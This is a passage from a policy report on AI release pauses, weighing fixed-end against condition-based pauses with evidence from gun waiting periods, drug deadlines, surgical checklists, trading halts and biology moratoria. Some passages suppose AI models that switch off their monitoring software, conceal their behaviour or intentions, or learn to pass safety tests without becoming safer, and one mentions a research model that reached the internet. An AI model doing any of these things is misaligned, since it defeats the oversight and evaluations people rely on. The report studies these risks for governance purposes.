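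Glöckner (2016) raised a second problem in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*. Granting parole took about two minutes longer on average than refusing it. A judge who could see that the next case would be long might sensibly take a break first, which would leave mostly quick refusals at the end of a session. In Glöckner's simulations, this habit alone produced a sharp drop in approvals. It may not explain the whole pattern, but the original figure almost certainly exaggerates the effect of fatigue.

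Even if the effect is real, we can't infer from it which way tired people at a laboratory would lean. A tired judge who takes the easy option keeps a prisoner in jail, but at a company that has announced a launch date and booked the staff, the easy option is to go ahead with the launch.

### Slack and subtle problems

The experiments above measured how well people answer questions they are given, but not whether people notice that there is a question to answer. OpenAI's slowness to understand its agents' traffic suggests that busy laboratories may have the most to gain at this earlier step.

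Raemon, who works at Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, argues that when people lack slack, meaning time and energy not committed in advance, they first stop thinking about things that seem slightly odd. They still deal with urgent problems because they have to, and they eventually rest because exhaustion forces them to, but nothing forces them to think about an oddity. They don't realize they have stopped, because they never find out what they would have noticed. The argument came out of a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth after a winter in which the Lightcone team had taken on too many projects at once.

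A related post, *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, says that whether it makes sense to give up sleep and leisure depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people understand the problem. Skipping sleep can help if the work ends in five hours, but over a year a person will do more by sleeping normally. Extra hours get the work done sooner when people know exactly what to do; otherwise, they are better off protecting their general ability to think and learn. By this reasoning, engineers who have found a security hole should stay late and close it, while those who have found behaviour they can't explain should probably go home.

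Neither post offers measurements, and both draw on the experience of people who already worry about burnout. The claim about subtle problems is also hard to test, because nobody logs a problem they don't notice. A laboratory could start testing it by searching its records after an incident for the first visible sign, then checking whether missed signs cluster in the busiest weeks.

The usual reply is that the benefits of rest do not settle how much rest to take, because people also get things done in the extra hours. Some say they can keep up 60 or 70 hours a week for years when they enjoy the work. Rest raises total output only if it adds more to the remaining hours than the lost hours would have produced. A team that stops for 14 days a year loses about 4% of its time, so its ordinary output breaks even if it works about 4% better on the other 351 days. A rested team might manage that,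 but nobody has measured it at an AI laboratory.

This calculation doesn't work for a release decision, because the decision's value doesn't depend on how many hours it takes. If a rested team is even slightly more likely to stop a release that would do great damage, the pause could be worth far more than two weeks of lost work. But if the team would have spent that time looking for security flaws, resting could make the release more dangerous.

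### From one tired person to a decision over weeks

Most of this research concerns one person deciding within minutes or hours. A frontier laboratory decides on a release over weeks, through test results, meetings and many small choices, and the people involved can sleep in between. Some effects of a sleepless night should therefore wear off, but others could last. A tired engineer may choose the wrong test in the first week, and colleagues may rely on its result in the fourth.

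Working in a group can protect against one person's fatigue. In the Boston hospital, colleagues who were not on the interns' schedule caught most of the serious errors. A safety team offers the same protection only if its members review the evidence separately and at least some of them are rested. There is little research on tired groups. Harrison and Horne mention studies of bomber crews and artillery teams that went without sleep, but note that neither reported how team members interacted.

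Groups also face pressures that sleep does not relieve. Thiokol's engineers had the right answer at 8:45 p.m., and two of them repeated their objections while the company conferred. But their managers had a customer to satisfy, and the engineers now had to prove that a launch would fail. Another day would have given the engineers more time to make their case, but the same managers would still have had the same customer to satisfy.

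Deadlines can distort decisions in a similar way, even when everyone is rested. The evidence on drug regulators who approve medicines just before a legal deadline applies more closely to an AI laboratory than the evidence on sleep does. When OpenAI's testers had a week for GPT-4o, each day they spent on an unexpected result left one day less for the remaining tests, however well rested they were.

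The two problems therefore need different remedies. Suppose Heron's testers finish on 10 July, exhausted, and the executives are due to decide on 15 July. Sending the testers home for three days would deal with their fatigue, as long as nobody saved up work for their return. It would not reduce the pressure from a bonus that depends on a July launch, or from a launch date that executives have already given customers. To reduce that pressure, the company would have to postpone the launch or give the decision to somebody who loses nothing by saying no.

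## Have imposed waiting periods improved decisions in other fields?

Rules in several fields already make people wait before a risky step or make officials decide by a set date. They cover gun purchases, drug approvals, surgery, share trading and some research on dangerous viruses. Researchers have done large statistical studies of the rules for guns and drugs, but nobody has measured whether the pauses in virus research improved decisions.

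### Handgun waiting periods

Some American states make handgun buyers wait, typically for two to seven days, before taking the gun home. The wait does not change who may own a gun, and buyers who still want the gun after the wait can have it.

In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) expected a short delay to save lives because anger and suicidal impulses usually pass. They cite research showing that domestic violence rises by 10% after the local football team loses a game it was expected to win. A buyer acting on impulse may have calmed down by the time the gun arrives, or may have lost the opportunity to use it. The wait may also deter someone with a passing grudge from ordering a gun at all.

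The researchers collected every change in state waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014. They then compared how gun deaths changed in states that adopted a wait with how they changed elsewhere over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, controls for constant differences between states and for anything that affects all states equally. States with a wait had about 17% fewer gun homicides than expected from the comparison, or 36 fewer a year in an average state, and 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides.

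A state that adopts a waiting period may also be changing its policing at the same time, which could reduce deaths too. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait from February 1994 until an instant background check replaced it in November 1998. Nineteen states had a wait only because of this law, so their own politics did not determine the timing. The estimated reduction was again 17% for gun homicides, and it was 6% for gun suicides. Homicides by other means did not rise significantly, so would-be killers apparently did not switch weapons. Some estimates suggest that a few suicidal people switched methods.

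These results are less certain than the two matching 17% figures make them look. An earlier study of the Brady Act counted some states as newly affected even though they already had a waiting period. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently, and they say this correction is why they found a clear effect on homicide in the years the earlier study covered. Their suicide result did not hold up when they allowed for a separate long-term trend in each state.

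Later estimates are much smaller. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates that a waiting period, from its fifth year onwards, reduces gun homicides by 1% and gun suicides by 2%. The 95% range for homicides runs from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, so even the largest fall in that range is smaller than 17%. The estimate for all gun deaths is a 5% fall, which is odd because homicides and suicides make up about 97% of those deaths. The estimates are evidently too imprecise to be consistent with each other.

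Reviews of the research also tend to rate the evidence on suicide as stronger than the evidence on homicide, whereas Luca and his colleagues emphasised the homicide finding. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that waiting periods may reduce gun suicides but that evidence of an effect on homicides is limited. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a review that rated the evidence on suicide as "moderate". A wait of a few days probably prevents some suicides, but whether it prevents homicides is unclear.

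Federal gun law also sets a time limit on a review. A dealer must request a background check, which normally takes minutes. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains that if the authorities have not finished after three business days, the sale goes ahead by default. The law may therefore impose no wait on a buyer with a clean record, and it can let a buyer with a complicated record get the gun because the check was slow.

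### Drug-approval deadlines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs in the two decades before 1992. Patients' groups and drug companies complained that it was too slow. Congress then let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, Congress set a limit of six months for reviewing drugs that offered an important advance and twelve months for the rest, and later cut the twelve months to ten. The FDA had to complete nine in ten reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Unlike a late gun check, a late review did not lead to automatic approval.

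In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA officials challenged the data, and the researchers published a correction. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the same question in a longer series of drugs.

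The deadlines appear to have changed the timing of approvals. Under the six-month limit, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chance of approval had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before 1992 there was no such peak, and approvals in the sixth month were unusually rare.

The researchers then followed 337 drugs submitted after the deadlines began, comparing those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later needing a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American label, and 6.9 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. The second figure is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, and the reported error implies a range from about 1.5 to about 32.

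Drugs that raise difficult questions may take until the deadline to review and may also be more dangerous regardless of how long the review lasts. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience, and in a separate analysis matched similar drugs. They acknowledge that these methods cannot rule out every other explanation. Their comparison group also combines drugs approved early with drugs approved late, so it does not directly show what would have happened if reviewers had spent another month on a rushed drug.

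The dispute with the FDA also continued when *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, criticized the 2012 analysis. Nardinelli was among the FDA officials who had objected to the 2008 paper. To an outside reader, the direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is unsettled.

Deadlines probably harm drug reviews by rushing work on the label and reducing outside consultation, but this is hard to prove. Reviewers settle the label's wording, including its warnings, near the end of the process. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that the deadlines left too little time for debate and made them rush this work. The agency also consulted its outside advisory committees about fewer drugs once it had deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues found some sign that drugs approved near the deadline were especially likely to miss this step, but only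 in one of two analyses. They present the whole explanation as preliminary.

They also accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, because sick people got useful drugs sooner. A study of safety problems does not count the patients who would have died waiting for those drugs.

Reviewers sometimes take longer than a target date allows. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had delayed decisions on two drugs in a new fast-track programme after its scientists raised concerns. One decision was delayed by two weeks over trial data and the risk of abuse, and the other by more than a month over reports of side effects, including a death. The programme had promised decisions within a month or two, but its staff could still take longer.

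### A stop before the first incision

Surgical teams in many countries stop for a minute or so before the surgeon cuts. They confirm aloud the patient's identity, the operation and its site on the body, and anyone can raise a concern. This "time out" is part of a checklist that came out of a World Health Organization campaign launched in June 2008. According to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*, hospitals in England and Wales had to adopt it by February 2010. The surgeon waits until the team has finished the list, so this is a condition-based pause.

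In the first large test of the checklist, Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients at eight hospitals around the world before and after the hospitals introduced it. Urbach and colleagues (2014) did the same across Ontario, where hospitals had adopted checklists under pressure from the provincial government. Their study covered about 109,000 patients before the change and 106,000 after it, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports that deaths fell by 47% in the first study and by 8.5% in Ontario, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

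Neither study had a control group, so anything else that improved in the hospitals at the time would have looked like an effect of the checklist. The eight hospitals had also agreed to take part in a research project, and their staff knew that somebody was watching the results. In Ontario, fewer patients died to begin with, which left less room for improvement. The Ontario result does not rule out a modest benefit, but it makes it hard to believe that the checklist generally halves deaths.

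Other hospitals have reported a wide range of results in between. The heart surgery checklist at the teaching hospital was associated with a 62% fall in deaths. An Australian study found a 23% fall, and an Italian one found fewer deaths within 90 days but not within 30. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study of 6,935 patients in which infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths barely changed and infections after several other kinds of surgery did not clearly improve. When researchers measure a dozen outcomes, one or two will often improve by chance.

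A likely reason for the variation is that a hospital can adopt the checklist without the conversation it is meant to prompt. A nurse can read out the list while the surgeon arranges the instruments and nobody listens. A team reporting on South Carolina's checklist programme in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* argues that the list works only if surgical teams change how they behave. The team therefore built a twelve-part programme to help hospitals introduce the list. If that is right, the one-minute pause is necessary for the conversation but does little without it. None of these studies separates the effect of pausing from the effect of the questions.

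### Trading halts

Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall by a set amount. American regulators and exchanges introduced these "circuit breakers" after the crash of October 1987. As *Critical Market Crashes* explains, the halt is supposed to give brokers time to contact their clients, who may want to change their orders or need to put up more money. People who were selling because everyone else was can look at the news and think again.

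The difficulty is that traders know the trigger in advance. Suppose trading will stop once the market has fallen 7%, and it is already down 6%. An investor who may want to sell that day has a good reason to sell immediately, because in ten minutes it may be impossible. If enough investors think this way, their sales push the market's loss to 7% and cause the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect.

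In January 2016, a new rule in China stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On the first trading day of the year, the market fell 5%, and the loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. The same thing happened three days later, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Chinese shares might have fallen sharply that week anyway, since investors were worried about the currency and the economy, but the 15-minute break did not calm them.

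The wider evidence is mixed. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, France, Switzerland and Israel had strict trading halts in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses, though this does not show that the halts caused them. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) cites work in which traders hurried to sell as an index approached its limit, so that the halt sometimes produced the sharp fall it was meant to prevent. In the paper's own computer simulation, circuit breakers did limit falls. However, its comparison of circuit breakers with price limits applies only to falls that start with mistaken orders in a single company's shares, rather than with bad news.

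### Pauses in biology

Biologists have paused their own research at least twice because they feared what it might create, and the American government has imposed a pause on them once. These cases resemble AI development more closely than gun purchases do, but there is no death rate to compare before and after. The only evidence is what people did with the time and how each pause ended.

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. They also called for an international meeting, and in February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California.

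The participants sorted experiments by risk and set precautions for each level. Riskier work needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. Most of the research could then resume. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into formal guidelines in 1976. The feared accidents did not occur, and officials later relaxed the rules. This outcome is equally consistent with the precautions having worked and with the experiments having been less dangerous than people feared.

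The second voluntary pause began in January 2012, after two research teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The scientists ended it themselves, after three leading flu researchers had argued that the conditions for restarting "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". NIH issued its rules for funding the research in February 2013, a few weeks after the pause ended.

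The third pause had no fixed end date. In 2014 federal laboratories reported a series of safety failures, including forgotten vials of smallpox and shipments of live anthrax that should have been dead. None of these involved engineered viruses, but in October the White House stopped federal funding for "gain-of-function" work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous or easier to catch. Funding would resume once the government adopted a new policy. Agency heads could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

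Officials used the pause for the work they had promised. The National Academies held two symposia, a contractor delivered a study of risks and benefits, and NIH commissioned an ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*. In May 2016 an expert board recommended rules. One of its ideas, which Epstein considers a significant advance, was that the government should decide which experiments need extra review by how dangerous the resulting virus would be, and stop relying on a list of named viruses.

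The pause lasted another 19 months, as long as the scientific work had taken, while officials turned the recommendations into policy. The health department resumed funding in December 2017. Other federal agencies never wrote their own policies, so the pause formally remained in force for them.

In the new review's first seven years, the health department examined only four proposals. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did work that might create such viruses. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research is not reviewed, and Epstein finds neither possibility reassuring. Three years of deliberation produced a better rule on paper, but it is unclear how many decisions the rule has changed.

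### Which of these mechanisms could work at an AI laboratory?

The gun evidence doesn't apply well to frontier model releases. A waiting period helps a furious or suicidal buyer because the feeling fades within days, but the motives for releasing a model usually last longer. The developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, had planned its release for months, and its executives would want the revenue just as much after a 14-day delay. A short wait might help in the unusual case where a rival's surprise launch tempts executives to bring their own release forward overnight.

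A company under commercial pressure resembles a trader in a falling market, who still has the same reasons to sell after a 15-minute trading halt. The trader also knows what will trigger the halt and can rush to sell before it, just as a laboratory that expected a pause could rush to finish work beforehand.

The checklist may be more useful for catching configuration errors than its mixed results suggest. Such errors played a part in several of the 2026 incidents, including the September case in which an OpenAI research model reached the internet. A surgical time out is meant to catch this type of mistake, in which competent people assume that somebody else has checked. Before a cyber evaluation starts, two engineers could take ten minutes to confirm that the test environment has no route to the outside world. A checklist would not help anyone decide whether a model that conceals its behaviour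 is safe to release, because that question can't be settled by checking items on a list.

The biology pauses are the closest parallel to a pause before training. A small group of experts feared an accident that could spread beyond the laboratory, and they needed rules that did not yet exist. The parallel is weaker on financial risk and government control. The biologists risked losing credit for a discovery, while an AI company risks losing customers and investors. The US government could also stop much of the virus research by withholding grants, but it cannot use grants to stop companies that pay for their own training runs. The gain-of-function rules have never covered privately funded work.

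### What the drug deadlines imply for a fixed end date

Drug approval is the most relevant case for a pause with a fixed end. In both, specialists must judge a complicated product from incomplete evidence by a deadline everyone knows, while its maker waits to sell it.

The FDA's deadline set a maximum time, whereas a fixed-end pause sets a minimum wait for the developer. But the end of that wait can become a deadline for the people working during it. Suppose a 30-day pause holds back Heron's release until 14 August, and outside evaluators use the month to examine it. On 10 August they discover that Heron sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. They have four days to find out how often this happens and why, and the developer has already told its customers to expect the model on the 14th.

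If Heron's evaluators behave like the FDA's staff, they will finish on time and cut the work that comes last. The FDA's staff seem to have cut outside advice and the careful wording of warnings. Heron's evaluators might cut a second opinion on the monitoring problem and a clear account of it for the executives. They would also have less power than the drug reviewers, who could refuse approval. Under a pure fixed-end pause, Heron goes on sale on 14 August whatever the evaluators write.

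The FDA approved so many drugs in the last weeks because it stood to lose money if it was late, so a fixed date without such a penalty should distort decisions less. Amodei's proposed waiting period might avoid the problem if the agency could extend a wait already under way without its staff being penalized. If they had to justify every extra day to an impatient industry, day 60 would start to work like the FDA's six-month deadline. A regulator could also stop the clock while it waits for missing information, as merger authorities do.

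### Where waiting seems to have helped

Pauses have the best claim to success in preventing gun suicides, in some surgical checklists and at Asilomar. In each case, something specific was supposed to happen during the wait, and the wait was long enough for it. A suicidal impulse can pass in a few days. A surgical team can confirm the patient's name in a minute. The Asilomar biologists had a meeting to prepare for and a set of rules to write. The flu pause also had a purpose, but the original 60 days were far too short for it, and the researchers had to keep extending the pause.

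The person who waited could also still change course. A gun buyer can cancel the purchase, a surgeon can stop the operation and a funder can refuse a grant. Checklists appear to do little where the surgical team treats the pause as a formality, perhaps because nobody expects an answer to change what happens next. An AI laboratory would have the same problem if its leaders committed to a launch before a 30-day review of the model began.

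The effect of a waiting period also depends on whether people can get around it. A state's waiting period applies at every licensed gun dealer, so an angry buyer can't avoid it by going to another shop in the same state. Asilomar depended on a small community where everyone knew who was doing the banned experiments. Traders, by contrast, could act before the halt took effect.

The best of this evidence comes from settings with thousands of deaths to count, yet researchers still disagree about whether gun waiting periods reduce homicide by 17% or by almost nothing. The leading AI companies together make perhaps a few dozen major release decisions a year. If a mandatory pause prevented one bad decision in ten, detecting the difference from the outcomes alone could take many years.

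## Should a pause end on a fixed date or when conditions are met?

Nobody can yet measure which pauses lead to better decisions about AI models, so the argument over how a pause should end rests mainly on incentives and on how much people trust whoever would decide.

### The case for a guaranteed end

A company that knows when a pause will end can plan around it. The developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, could reserve chips for the day the pause ends, tell customers when to expect the product and keep its engineers. If the end depended on a regulator's judgement, the developer and its investors would have to guess when work could resume.

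A fixed date also makes a pause easier to accept for people who would tolerate a short delay but fear a permanent ban. Matthew Barnett voiced this fear when people who thought AI dangerous debated pausing it online in 2023. Scott Alexander summarises the debate in *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Barnett argued that people might lose control of a pause's length once it starts. He pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, and to regulators so strict that almost nobody could build a nuclear power plant.

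An AI pause that ends only when developers prove their models are safe could become permanent without anybody proposing it. If a model might be hiding its intentions, no ordinary test will prove that it is safe. Officials would then have to choose between lifting the pause without proof and extending it for another six months. The extension would probably be easier to defend, and they would face the same choice six months later.

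The historical evidence for this fear is mixed. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government shut its oldest reactors under a three-month moratorium. That summer, parliament voted to close every nuclear plant, and the last three shut in 2023. But Germany had already planned in 2002 to give up nuclear power, so the accident mostly revived an old policy. The nuclear powers' 1958 moratorium on nuclear weapons testing collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and a treaty established a lasting ban two years later.

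Germany's moratorium had an end date but became permanent, while the American pause on gain-of-function research had no end date and the health department lifted it after three years. An end date cannot bind a later parliament, but it means that supporters of the pause need a new decision to extend it. If a pause instead lasts until conditions are met, the people who want to resume need a decision to end it.

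An end date can also apply to the law itself, leaving each individual pause open-ended. S. 2938, a Senate bill from September 2025, would create a federal programme for evaluating AI that would lapse after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Such an expiry date would guard against permanent restrictions without forcing a regulator to allow the release of a particular model on day 60.

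A pause with a fixed end date also does not require an agreed test of safety. OpenAI's testers could not determine whether Astra was safe, so a law requiring proof of safety would have held the model back until somebody invented a better test. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. A pause that ended only when they knew could last many years. Lifland wants a slowdown of that length, but opponents would reasonably call it a ban.

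Finally, a guaranteed end takes power away from officials. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticized Amodei for devoting pages of his legislative plan to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could switch it off. An official who decides when a pause ends could ask for something in return, such as cheap access for the government or a change in how the model answers political questions.

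In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order restricted access to the models and did not pause their development, and the department may have had good reasons that it could not publish. But a company that receives such an order does not know what it would have to change to get it lifted.

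### What happens on the last day?

The organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the open letter asking for one. According to Astral Codex Ten, the letter was a compromise, and people signed it to show support for one of the stronger or more specific positions behind it. Most people thought that the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause might not have stopped anything. When it ended, the situation would be roughly the same as before, except that rivals might have caught up and faster chips might allow a sudden jump in capability.

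A developer can wait out any pause with a guaranteed end. Nothing it finds or fixes will change the end date, so the rule gives it no reason to look for problems. It can spend a 60-day pause preparing experiments to run when the pause ends. Under a waiting period like Amodei's, it can also continue its research with the previous model, which is why Gould and Bostock estimate that the wait would achieve so little. A conscientious developer would use the time well, but it might have tested the model carefully even without a law.

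A bad finding also doesn't change a fixed end date. Work resumes on schedule unless the developer chooses to hold the model back or a regulator has a separate power to restrict it.

Critics also expect people to resume the original argument just before the pause expires. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to the 2023 letter, predicts that some people would demand another six months, some would want to lift the moratorium and others would propose different rules. Companies would then struggle to plan hiring, research spending and new products.

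Supporters of a fixed end date expect it to make planning easier, while Brookings expects it to make planning harder. Each could be right about a different kind of pause. A 60-day wait after every training run would become routine once companies had seen it end on schedule a few times. A single national moratorium would have no such record, and its original supporters would have a reason to campaign for its renewal.

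A fixed end date at least forces supporters of a pause to make their case again, with whatever evidence they have gathered. But Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that the question of when to lift one would become a culture war almost unconnected with the state of safety research. The same could happen with a condition-based pause, because politicians can fight just as hard over whether a developer has met a condition.

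### Coordinated pausing

The best argument for a condition-based pause is that it lasts as long as the repair takes, whether that is a day or a year. It also gives the developer a strong reason to fix the problem.

Alaga and Schuett worked out the most detailed version in 2023. Their scheme starts when a frontier model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design biological weapons. The developer then stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and stops publishing related research. After a warning, other developers do the same with their own similar models.

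The first developer then isolates the model, protects it from theft and investigates why it failed. The developer tries to make the model safer, for example by retraining it, and adds controls on who can use it and how. Work resumes once the model reaches a "safety threshold".

Alaga and Schuett suggest that resuming should be harder than avoiding a pause. Suppose Heron is allowed to succeed in at most four of 20 simulated break-ins, and it succeeds in five. After retraining, it succeeds in four. Heron may have become safer, or it may only have learned to do worse on those 20 tests, so it would have to pass a broader and harder set before work resumes.

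The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to end the pause.

| Version | Who tests the models | Who decides when work resumes | What a developer risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The developer or an outside group | Each developer | Public criticism |
| Contract among developers | An outside auditor | The developers together | Contractual penalties |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Damages for breach of contract |
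| Law | An auditor | A regulator, on the auditor's advice | Fines |

Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor offers the best balance between what would help society and what companies might accept, and they eventually want a legal requirement. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could do the job, now called METR. METR has since reviewed some of OpenAI's safeguards, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let it assess the company's models and safety practices. These are steps towards a shared auditor, but deciding when a company may resume is a much bigger role than assessing its work.

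The scheme depends on judgement because Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, which models count as similar, or how well a developer must understand a failure before resuming. They acknowledge these gaps and expect that whoever ends the pause will need discretion. They also cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but those experts could still disagree about whether a particular model meets that standard.

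Astra's possible "Critical" cyber rating in August 2026 shows how hard these judgements would be. Under coordinated pausing, Anthropic and Google would have had to decide quickly whether their own models were similar enough to stop too. A wrong decision could have cost them billions of dollars or left a dangerous model in use.

Companies could also manipulate the trigger. A developer might train a model to pass the tests without making it safer. A company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test because its rivals would have to stop while it caught up. A leading company might try to trigger a pause to protect its position. Alaga and Schuett recommend keeping some tests secret, running evaluations openly enough for others to check, and protecting whistleblowers.

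Competition law is another obstacle, because American and European law both restrict agreements between rivals to limit their activities. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could make separate commitments, or that an auditor could pass on the warnings so that the companies never discuss a pause with each other, but they don't claim to have settled the legal question.

A more basic objection is that the tests may not work. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Companies could then continue to take risks "with a stamp of approval". A pause that ends on a fixed date gives no such approval, because everyone knows it ends regardless of the test results.

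### The call for a permanent ban

Representative Casar and Senator Sanders oppose letting paused AI development resume automatically. Their bill, as summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban the development and use of superintelligent AI. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had established safety rules and a way to review models.

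When that pause ended, developers would still need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If the agency did not respond, the developer would have to keep waiting.

Developers would have no control over when the pause ended. They could solve every known safety problem and still have to wait while Congress funded the agency and its staff wrote the rules. During the gain-of-function pause, officials took 19 months to turn finished recommendations into a policy. Sanders used a similar condition in an earlier bill, introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Members of Congress who liked the moratorium could prolong it by blocking that law.

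Supporters think people who want to build a potentially catastrophic technology should have to show that it is safe. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. For someone with that view, a pause that ends before anybody has solved the problem only delays the catastrophe.

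The ban defines superintelligence as any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This is broader than the usual meaning, since most researchers use the word for systems far beyond the best human experts. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. If a court agreed with him, the permanent ban could cover a model that customers were already using, and the new agency would have to supervise its destruction.

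The bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress of September 2026.

### How merger review adds time

American merger law sets a fixed waiting period that regulators can extend. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then normally wait 30 days before completing it. If the agencies do nothing in that time, the companies may proceed. The agencies can also end the wait early.

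In roughly 2% or 3% of cases, the agency handling the merger makes a "second request" for much more information before the 30 days run out. The companies must then wait until they have supplied it, and usually another 30 days after that. If the agency still objects, it has to ask a federal court to stop the merger.

This arrangement answers some of the worries about official power. The agency must request the information by a deadline, and the companies can shorten the wait by replying quickly. The agency cannot delay a merger indefinitely by refusing to decide, because it must eventually either persuade a judge to stop the merger or let the companies go ahead. The end of the wait does not mean the merger is approved, and the government can still challenge it after the companies have completed it.

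Difficult cases take much longer than the two 30-day periods suggest. Companies often promise to wait several more weeks or months after supplying the information, because an agency that runs out of time may sue as a precaution. A serious investigation commonly lasts about a year. The wait is therefore predictable for most companies but long and uncertain for a few.

An AI law could work the same way. Every new frontier model would wait 60 days, and an agency that found a specific problem could demand logs, access or further tests. The wait would pause until the developer provided them, then run for another 30 days. Amodei's proposal already includes an agency that could extend the wait. A law modeled on merger review would also limit the extension and leave any further delay to a judge.

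However, judges have decades of precedent on when a merger harms competition and almost none on whether a model is safe enough to help build its successor. Mistakes are also easier to correct in merger cases, because a court can order a company to sell a business it bought but cannot retrieve stolen model weights. It would therefore make sense to let an AI agency extend the first wait if a serious question remained unanswered, and to require stronger evidence only if the agency wanted to block the model for longer.

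### When the reviewer is late

OpenAI has proposed a time limit on reviews with a different default. Its June 2026 blueprint for federal law would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before public release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) annotates the blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

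Under OpenAI's plan, Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty.

This default prevents an underfunded or hostile agency from stopping a model by doing nothing. OpenAI would also delay the requirement until CAISI had the expertise and capacity to carry it out. A developer that cooperated fully would not lose months of sales because a government office was short of engineers.

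Khan objects that CAISI would be more likely to miss its deadlines if several complicated models arrived at once, and developers could then release models that nobody had finished checking. A House draft implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects the cost of hiring experts to be a tighter limit than computing power. Khan suggests either matching the budget to the number of evaluations or replacing the automatic permission to release with a short extension.

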